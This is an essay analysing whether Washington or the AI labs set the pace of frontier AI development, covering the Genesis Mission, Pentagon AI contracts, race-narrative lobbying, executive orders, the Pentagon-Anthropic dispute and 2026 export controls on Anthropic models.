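The blogger Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts, including the arrival of reasoning models, had held up or were on course, but most of the political ones had failed or reversed. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's theory as well as his record, because he thought that progress in AI would itself force the government to take over, and the takeover did not happen even though the progress came roughly on time. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed a takeover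 in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still calling for one at the end of October.

His deadline runs to 2028, however, and the original Manhattan Project also started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. Full-scale work began only in December 1941, 28 months after the letter. Twenty-eight months after the commission's report will be March 2027, so it is too early to say that Washington has been slower this time.

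But the comparison also works against Aschenbrenner. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official sluggishness had cost the bomb project at least a year. Only a government was going to pay for an atomic bomb, so the work had to wait for one, whereas the AI labs went ahead without waiting. Dubach also points out that states could control the uranium and plutonium that a bomb requires, whereas anyone who steals a finished model can copy it without limit. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that states can control advanced chips as they controlled uranium. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

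### Dominance and the Genesis Mission

In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the Manhattan Project proposal had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Axios (2025) reported in February that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that Congress and the administration had little interest in regulating AI companies.

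Official language has since moved closer to the proposal. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Computer Weekly highlighted the plan's comparison with the race to the Moon. On its *AI Action Plan* website, the administration predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

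Dominance, though, is a much vaguer goal than landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The plan doesn't name a capability for the country to reach or a date for reaching it. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarizes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international security, and the first is largely about removing obstacles for companies.

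The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that officials have most often likened to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, or about 7 percent growth a year. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year, and a new supercomputer called Lux. One project applies AI to the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants. Another is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. These figures count work that has begun, and it is too soon to know whether science has become more productive.

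The Genesis Mission's funding is modest compared with what the labs spend. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on short-notice compute in a single quarter. Other federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the mission, but that is about 4 percent of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would equal today.

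Individual awards are smaller. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million in October for projects entering their second phase and $96 million for early-career researchers. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was holding it back. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil has also had to rebut reports that his office was taking money from other research.

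The totals matter less than what the money buys. Companies have promised the mission $2.5 billion worth of compute, access to models, tokens and other help, which scientists use to work on energy, health or space. None of the work the department describes is meant to produce a general model stronger than the labs' own. A programme like this could do a lot for American science and still have little effect on when the next frontier model arrives. If anything, it depends on the labs to keep producing frontier models.

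### Frontier models in the military

The Pentagon has pushed harder. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, sent commanders a memo on "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War (2026)). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes this memo and two others from the same day as setting a wartime-speed agenda for AI. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* announced seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including AI-powered swarms, agents that help to manage battles, and GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to advanced commercial models. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth calling military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" in which speed wins.

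GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that one of Hegseth's orders requires the armed forces to receive the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. The 30 days begin when a company such as OpenAI or Google releases a model, so the company's decision helps set the Pentagon's pace.

Even so, the department has struggled to keep up. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, nearly eight months after the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Other parts of the military were faster. Users of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, had moved to ChatGPT and Grok months before September.

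The military already uses these models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes their use in operations across the Pentagon's intelligence and warfighting networks. But Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, talks about frontier development as something that happens outside the department. He told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one company's model, because the leader changes every month or perhaps every week and that company might have fallen behind. He wanted to use several suppliers instead. The Pentagon would have less need to protect itself against picking the wrong lab if it set the pace of development.

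Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email. That is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the department's systems lagging behind the products it wants.

The Pentagon's contracts are the best evidence that it commissions frontier AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for help with AI workflows for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each company agreed to build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence and automated decision-making,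 for up to $200 million. The prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on classified networks.

So the state has paid for some development as well as for finished products. But the companies were adapting technology they had already built for other customers, and the sums were too small to change how fast they built it. Spread over the two years of OpenAI's contract, $200 million is $25 million a quarter. That would have been less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when the contracts began, and about 0.15 percent a year later.

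In a contract document from early 2026, the Pentagon did ask for a different kind of model, a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the clause survived, but *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, the clause concerned how readily a model obeys, which a lab can change without making the model more capable.

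No publicly known American programme orders or pays for a new frontier model. A secret one is possible, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be too large to hide. Their verdict on the Manhattan Project proposal therefore still largely holds two years later. The US government has adopted the proposal's language and become more eager to buy AI, but it has left the labs to build frontier models.

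### Goals and obstacles

Defenders of the state-centred view can reply that commissioning is too narrow a test, because a government may also direct an industry by deciding what the country needs and making it easier for companies to provide it. The administration issued executive orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI on the same day it published the Action Plan. The Pentagon formed what Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, calls a SWAT team to remove barriers to AI development. Hegseth has also set terms for suppliers: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." A government can do all this without running its own laboratory. Aschenbrenner's own example is Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber in partnership with the military during the Second World War and later used what it had learned from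 bombers to make the 707 airliner. The B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project.

This argument has some merit, since faster permits can make later models arrive sooner. But the B-29 existed because the military wanted a bomber, whereas the labs were already pursuing "dominance" before anyone in Washington asked them to. The government's influence should be easiest to see where it and the labs want different things. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved its work to rivals that would accept its terms, but there is no sign that this made any lab's models improve faster.

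American policy is also less single-minded than the reply suggests. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a racing state's priorities would be to avoid slowing its own labs and to slow its competitors. Washington has often done the opposite. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Dubach notes that six months earlier Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its H200, a powerful AI processor, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. A government can have good reasons for either decision, including safety and money, but neither looks like the choice of a state whose main aim is to reach AGI first. Both fit better with what Katzke and Futerman described in 2024, a looser wish for a general technological lead.

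The state's role could grow quickly if private money ran short. Chatham House reports that investors are growing more sceptical that spending on frontier AI, which exceeded $300 billion for data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, will bring the promised returns. It expects that strategic rivalry could put governments under pressure to support the market. A government that funded the labs through a slump would have a large say in how fast they developed AI, even if it had played little part in starting them.

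## The case that companies and states push each other on

A third account holds that companies and governments give each other reasons to hurry, and that neither leads alone. Companies use the rivalry between nations to ask for contracts, electricity and lighter rules. Officials who accept the argument make winning a national goal, and the help they offer gives the companies more to compete for. This account explains why companies talk so much about China and why governments leave the work to companies, which would be odd if either side set the pace by itself.

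The fullest evidence for this account comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, a preprint that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell posted in spring 2026, and from the Transformer article that Liu based largely on it. The research follows the history of the race narrative from 2017 onward, using advertisements, white papers, testimony and submissions to government, and connects it with what the speakers wanted, including export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Liu also traces the money and jobs that linked companies, foundations and officials. This evidence shows who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not what governments would have done without lobbying.

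Liu's article also discloses that Transformer, which published it, is funded mainly by one of the organizations in the story, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Hashim, one of Liu's co-authors, edits Transformer, and the foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation financed OpenAI and two research institutes that helped shape President Biden's China policy, and it has close links with Anthropic. The article does name the foundation's network as an influence on Biden, but its most damaging examples concern other people, such as OpenAI's leaders and the investors around President Trump. Most of those examples are public documents, so readers can check them more easily than they can check how the examples were chosen.

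### Where the race narrative came from

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he used Chinese competition to argue against restrictions. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), his notes for the hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

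The argument was therefore in use well before there were chatbots to regulate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that the companies' allies also used it in 2022 against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Since the argument has been used against such different bills, it was probably prompted more by the bills than by the state of Chinese AI.

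But governments also helped create the fear. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already citing China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI for the same reason, and both won large contracts. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which had many members from industry, recommended a fivefold increase in that spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the export controls of October 2022, had worked at the commission and before that had studied existential risk at Oxford, a career that doesn't much resemble a corporate lobbyist's. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and attributes the cold war framing largely to state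 actors and policy pundits, who see AI's military uses as vital to national security.

### Four attempts at influence

The first was Sam Altman's 2017 sales pitch about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project. He repeated it to American intelligence officials, and when they asked how he knew, he said he had "heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports from the same investigation that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. Altman did not get the billions in federal funding he wanted.

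PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* describes a more ambitious idea that OpenAI's leaders also discussed. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly proposed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The plan would have deliberately created the dynamic that the third account describes, with a company starting a race between states to fund its own. OpenAI denies that anyone took such a plan seriously and says the discussions concerned cooperation between nations. Clark now works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but *The New Yorker* says it also saw documents from the time, and that executives dropped the plan only after employees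 talked about resigning.

The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 was more successful. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to China. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

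In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI's rivals made similar submissions, as Abiri shows. Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that a lack of energy might force American developers to move abroad. The July plan promised faster permits for data centres and more government purchases of AI, and discouraged US states from regulating it.

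President Trump had already made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" on 23 January, six weeks before Anthropic sent its submission to the White House and seven before OpenAI and Google sent theirs. Google's submission quotes the phrase and welcomes it. The companies were asking for particular favours in language the government had already chosen. The submissions are therefore rather poor evidence that companies persuaded this administration to race, but good evidence that they saw what they could gain from its desire to do so.

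Companies also make this argument in elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to back candidates who support AI and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race with China. Such spending does not guarantee a result. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, and supporters advertised it with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Arbel and Tokson recount, but Congress never enacted it.

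### What each side gets

According to the AI Now Institute, the race narrative brings AI companies government support and protects them from regulation. A company that seems essential to national strength can ask for help from its own government and from others that fear being left behind. It can present a new rule as a threat to the country as well as to its own profits. It may also come to look too strategically important to fail, which would make it easier to ask for a rescue. In AI Now's account, companies first used the argument mainly to fend off laws. More recently, governments have gone beyond deregulation and used direct investment, subsidies and export controls. Export controls have reduced American chip companies' sales, so the race narrative doesn't help every firm.

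Governments also benefit, because AI companies have become more willing to do military work. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses of its models in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models to American national security agencies that November. Google removed its own ban on AI for weapons in February 2025, although its employees had protested against such work for years. AI Now links these decisions to the US government increasingly treating AI as a security matter. If companies and states do push each other on, this is how a government's fear of a rival would influence companies, though they may simply have wanted the business.

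Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the political bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country gives up safety rules to get ahead and expects to restore them later from a position of strength. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, if the rules would have slowed companies down considerably, and if being ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country could accept permanent risks for a short-lived lead. He sees a similar bargain in Beijing, where the final rules on generative AI in July 2023 kept strict control of content but dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft. He admits that the evidence about motives there is more circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

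Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often cost companies little and can even help them, since investors like certainty. If he is right, the third account struggles to explain the pace of the race, because removing such rules would barely speed companies up. SB 1047, for example, would have added tests before a model's release, which need not slow work on the next model. Lobbying against such laws may greatly affect the danger to the public but have little effect on how fast capabilities advance. Requests for power, data centres and public money matter more to the pace, because granting them gives the labs more resources.

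### A belief that makes itself true

The companies' warnings could also change how governments see each other. Arbel and Tokson describe the result as a security dilemma, in which one state's precaution looks like a threat to another. Washington invests in AI because it fears falling behind. Beijing sees the investment as preparation for domination and spends more itself, which Washington takes as proof that its fear was justified. Both end up less secure, even if neither wanted to attack. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

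Whether a belief can have this effect depends on what the two states want. In the game in *Against racing to AGI*, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a government would race even if no company had ever mentioned China. Katzke and Futerman, however, think that holding back together is better than racing alone. Suppose we swap those two payoffs. Each state then gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If p is the probability that the rival will race, then on average

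racing is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

holding back is worth 0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p

Racing is therefore the better choice once p, the chance that the rival will race, exceeds one third. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent should hold back. If a lobbyist's false warning persuades it that the chance is 40 percent, it should race. Its rival then has good reason to race as well, so the warning soon becomes true.

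Real governments make repeated choices among many options, but parts of the process are visible in what American officials have said. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used a Chinese company's success to justify freeing American companies from rules. He said DeepSeek's R1 proved that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has gone further and said that moving too slowly with military AI is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

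There is less evidence that China has responded to the American narrative. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails, but this is a single remark. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also warns against treating AI as a zero-sum contest. Both are mainly warnings about the future, so the evidence that American companies and Washington encourage each other is much better than the evidence that Washington and Beijing have already talked each other into a race for AGI.

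### Perceived rivalry in four countries

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. It adapts the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that preparing for war built modern states. Wang expects competition over AI to have a milder version of the same effect. When political leaders see a sharp rivalry, they strengthen the state's ability to raise resources, compel companies, deliver public services such as research networks, and gather information. The new institutions then make leaders more alert to competition, which starts the process again.

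Wang read official statements and policies from 2017 onwards and found that all four states had expanded their powers, but to different degrees. The United States, which has named China as its rival, expanded its powers the most. France worries about American and Chinese dominance without singling out one competitor, and has relied more on regulation and smaller investments. Brazil, which has no obvious rival, was slow to act and did not officially connect AI with national sovereignty until July 2024.

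In France, too, a company and the state have helped each other. Mistral, the leading French lab, asked President Macron to put it in touch with Nvidia, and he intervened personally to help the two companies form a partnership. He later praised the deal for strengthening France's technological independence, though it tied a French company more closely to an American supplier. Governments have also adopted the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to build AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. The AI Now Institute points out that the term was coined by Nvidia, which sells the chips such a country would need.

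The study's design limits what it can prove. Wang deliberately chose four countries that had all strengthened the state, so the study includes no case in which leaders feared a rival and did nothing. The differences between Brazil and the United States help somewhat, but these countries also differ in wealth, military power and the size of their AI industries. Wang uses policy documents as evidence of both leaders' perceptions and the state's new capacities, so a government that publishes many alarmed strategies will score highly on both. Wang also counts Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, as state-led, although companies and investors promised the money. These problems don't refute the link between fear and state power, but the study doesn't show where the fear came from or whether a more active state made AI advance faster.

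### Capture or agreement

The lobbying record is consistent with two explanations. Officials may have let companies talk them into policies they would otherwise have rejected (capture), or they may have already wanted those policies and welcomed the support (agreement). Evidence that lobbyists were sincere doesn't rule out capture, because a sincere lobbyist can still change an official's mind. Liu grants that some advocates are true believers, and Alvin Graylin, who criticizes the race strategy in a paper for the Asia Society, accepts that it reflects genuine strategic concerns. Rendall and colleagues note that, in earlier rivalries, groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. AI labs have both, since they know more than officials do about what their models can do and they gain when officials are afraid of falling behind.

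The companies also disagree about what the race requires. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, replied at the same event that America would benefit from spreading its technology abroad (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covers both). Biden's officials took a view close to Amodei's. Trump's advisers have been closer to Su's, and some of them do not expect AGI soon. Trump adviser David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology. If officials can use the same race to justify opposite policies, the race narrative cannot explain which policy a government picks. The choice of advisers may explain more. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came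 from Andreessen Horowitz, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from Scale AI. But presidents tend to appoint people who already agree with them, so these careers are also consistent with either companies or governments driving the race.

The executive order that President Trump postponed on 21 May 2026 comes closest to a test, because officials had written a text and the companies' leaders intervened at a known time. The draft covered cybersecurity and the voluntary testing of new models. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all spoke with Trump between the evening before the planned signing and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the signing within hours and told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A source offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just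 hates regulation". Sacks hated the order too, but Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes him as a believer in a potentially existential race with China.

The lobbying very probably changed what happened that day, since Trump had been about to sign. But Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that it worked because Musk and the others could appeal to officials who already shared their views, including some in the vice president's office. Their calls turned a general dislike of regulation inside the White House into a decision. OpenAI supported the order, so the government had no single industry position to adopt. A weaker order followed twelve days later, which suggests that the order's opponents could delay and weaken the policy but not stop it.

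To distinguish capture from agreement, researchers would need to know what officials thought before companies lobbied them. Dated drafts and meeting records would help, especially if they showed that a clause changed after a meeting and that the new wording came from a company's submission. It would also help to compare officials who have industry ties with colleagues who saw the same intelligence but have no such ties. The most informative cases are those where fear of China and the companies' interests favor different policies. It is a sign of capture if officials regularly drop measures that they think would weaken China because those measures would hurt American companies. Officials who impose such measures despite the companies' protests have reasons of their own.

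## Whether Washington leads the labs or reacts to them

American policy since 2023 looks more like reaction to the labs than direction of them, though a few decisions don't fit and the government has caught up with the labs faster each time. Outsiders can't see what officials thought before companies lobbied them, but they can see when officials acted. If the government were directing the race, it would make decisions before companies had built the models in question, and those decisions would change what the companies built or how soon. A government that only reacts would usually act after a company's announcement, mostly to settle who may use the result.

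### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models tell the government about their safety tests and large computing clusters. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers this an important precedent because the government was treating frontier models and large clusters as more than private property. A cluster exists before the models trained on it, so officials were at least asking about the early stages of development. But a lab could carry on as before once it had filed its report, and OpenAI released o1 while the order was in force.

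President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks later said that R1 had proved Trump right, but it can't have been the reason for the repeal, because Trump had already promised during his campaign to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The repeal and the AI Action Plan that followed in July came from a change of president rather than from a new model.

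It is hard to name a model that came out sooner because of the repeal. The labs no longer had to file reports, but the reports had not stopped them from buying chips or training models. Some cooperation continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. xAI, Google and Microsoft later joined the voluntary testing, though the Commerce Department quickly took down the web page that announced it.

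The repeal's larger effect may have been to prevent the regular reporting rules that the Commerce Department had been working on. With those reports, officials would probably have known more about the labs' progress when the surprises of 2026 came.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon started its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts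 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The restrictions were only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Before the dispute, the department had not treated the restrictions as a danger, and it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

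On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day later.

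Anthropic had to bring two suits because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Roger Parloff explained in a live account of one hearing for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The suits ended differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had also backed away from their main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into models the military was using. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

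On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The company asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

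Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military networks. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

The government took the initiative in this dispute, but only over how an existing model could be used. Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to build a stronger model or to build one sooner. He might have directed development if he had used the Defense Production Act to order a new model, but he threatened only to compel service without the restrictions, and he did not use the act. The dispute may well have taught other labs that refusing the Pentagon has serious consequences, but there is no sign that it changed how fast any of them worked.

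### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it described as better than people at some hacking and cybersecurity tasks. The company did not release Mythos to the public, but gave access to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. It also offered to help the US government defend against the risks. Anthropic restricted its own model about two months before the White House had a policy for such models. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that does this has already accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

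Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of his policy, directly attributes the order to Mythos. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May after Sacks and several technology executives objected. Lawfare reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, compared with 30 in the final version. Opponents publicly warned about the race with China, but they also had a narrower legal worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

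Under the White House text, officials design secret tests of how well a model can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and a final clause says the section does not authorize any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

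The public could wait more than 30 days for a model because, as Just Security points out, the 30 days cover only the period before its release to trusted partners. If those partners then had exclusive access for another month, the public would wait two months. The order sets no maximum for this wait, and a developer and the government could even agree never to release the model widely.

The shorter window still matters for the public. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. In autumn 2026, Anthropic released its leading public models 69 days apart, and OpenAI released its own 75 days apart. If a 90-day review had begun on the date of each September release, both labs would have finished their November models before anyone else could use the September ones, so the public would always have been at least one model behind. But the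 labs could have kept working during the review, so the people who persuaded Trump to shorten the window probably affected access more than the speed of development.

The labs welcomed the final order. OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step. The Congressional Research Service, however, warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also describes a memorandum of 5 June in which the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. Within four days, the administration had planned both to inspect the labs' models and to use more of them, but it did not commission a model in either the order or the memorandum.

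### Fable 5 and the export-control directive

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of the more capable Mythos 5, which only selected users could access. Soon afterwards, according to press reports summarized by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business warned senior administration officials about a possible jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Amazon was well placed to notice one because cloud companies host the labs' models.

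On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used its power to control exports, which also covers foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality so quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

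Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The company understood that officials believed they had found a jailbreak, but said the officials had given it no details. It called the affair a "misunderstanding" and maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. Still, its statement said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but through a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence.

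A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. This version implies that Anthropic knew about the concerns before 12 June, which would make the directive less sudden than the company suggested. But the flaw could have been minor even if Anthropic handled the warning badly. The Cairo Review also discusses a third explanation, secret intelligence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but describes it as unlikely to have been the main reason. Full details remain classified or disputed.

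The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

Trump had signed the order disclaiming mandatory licences only ten days before the directive. In strict legal terms, the directive did not contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only its own section and the Commerce Department was using separate powers over exports. Developers could still conclude that the voluntary system would not protect them if they released a model officials disliked.

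The sequence of events is strong evidence that Washington reacts to the labs. Anthropic decided that Fable was ready and released it, a second company apparently noticed the problem, and only then did the government act. Officials seem to have depended on companies for both the model and the warning. The Cairo Review argues that cloud companies could become something like regulators of frontier AI, because labs depend on so few of them for computing.

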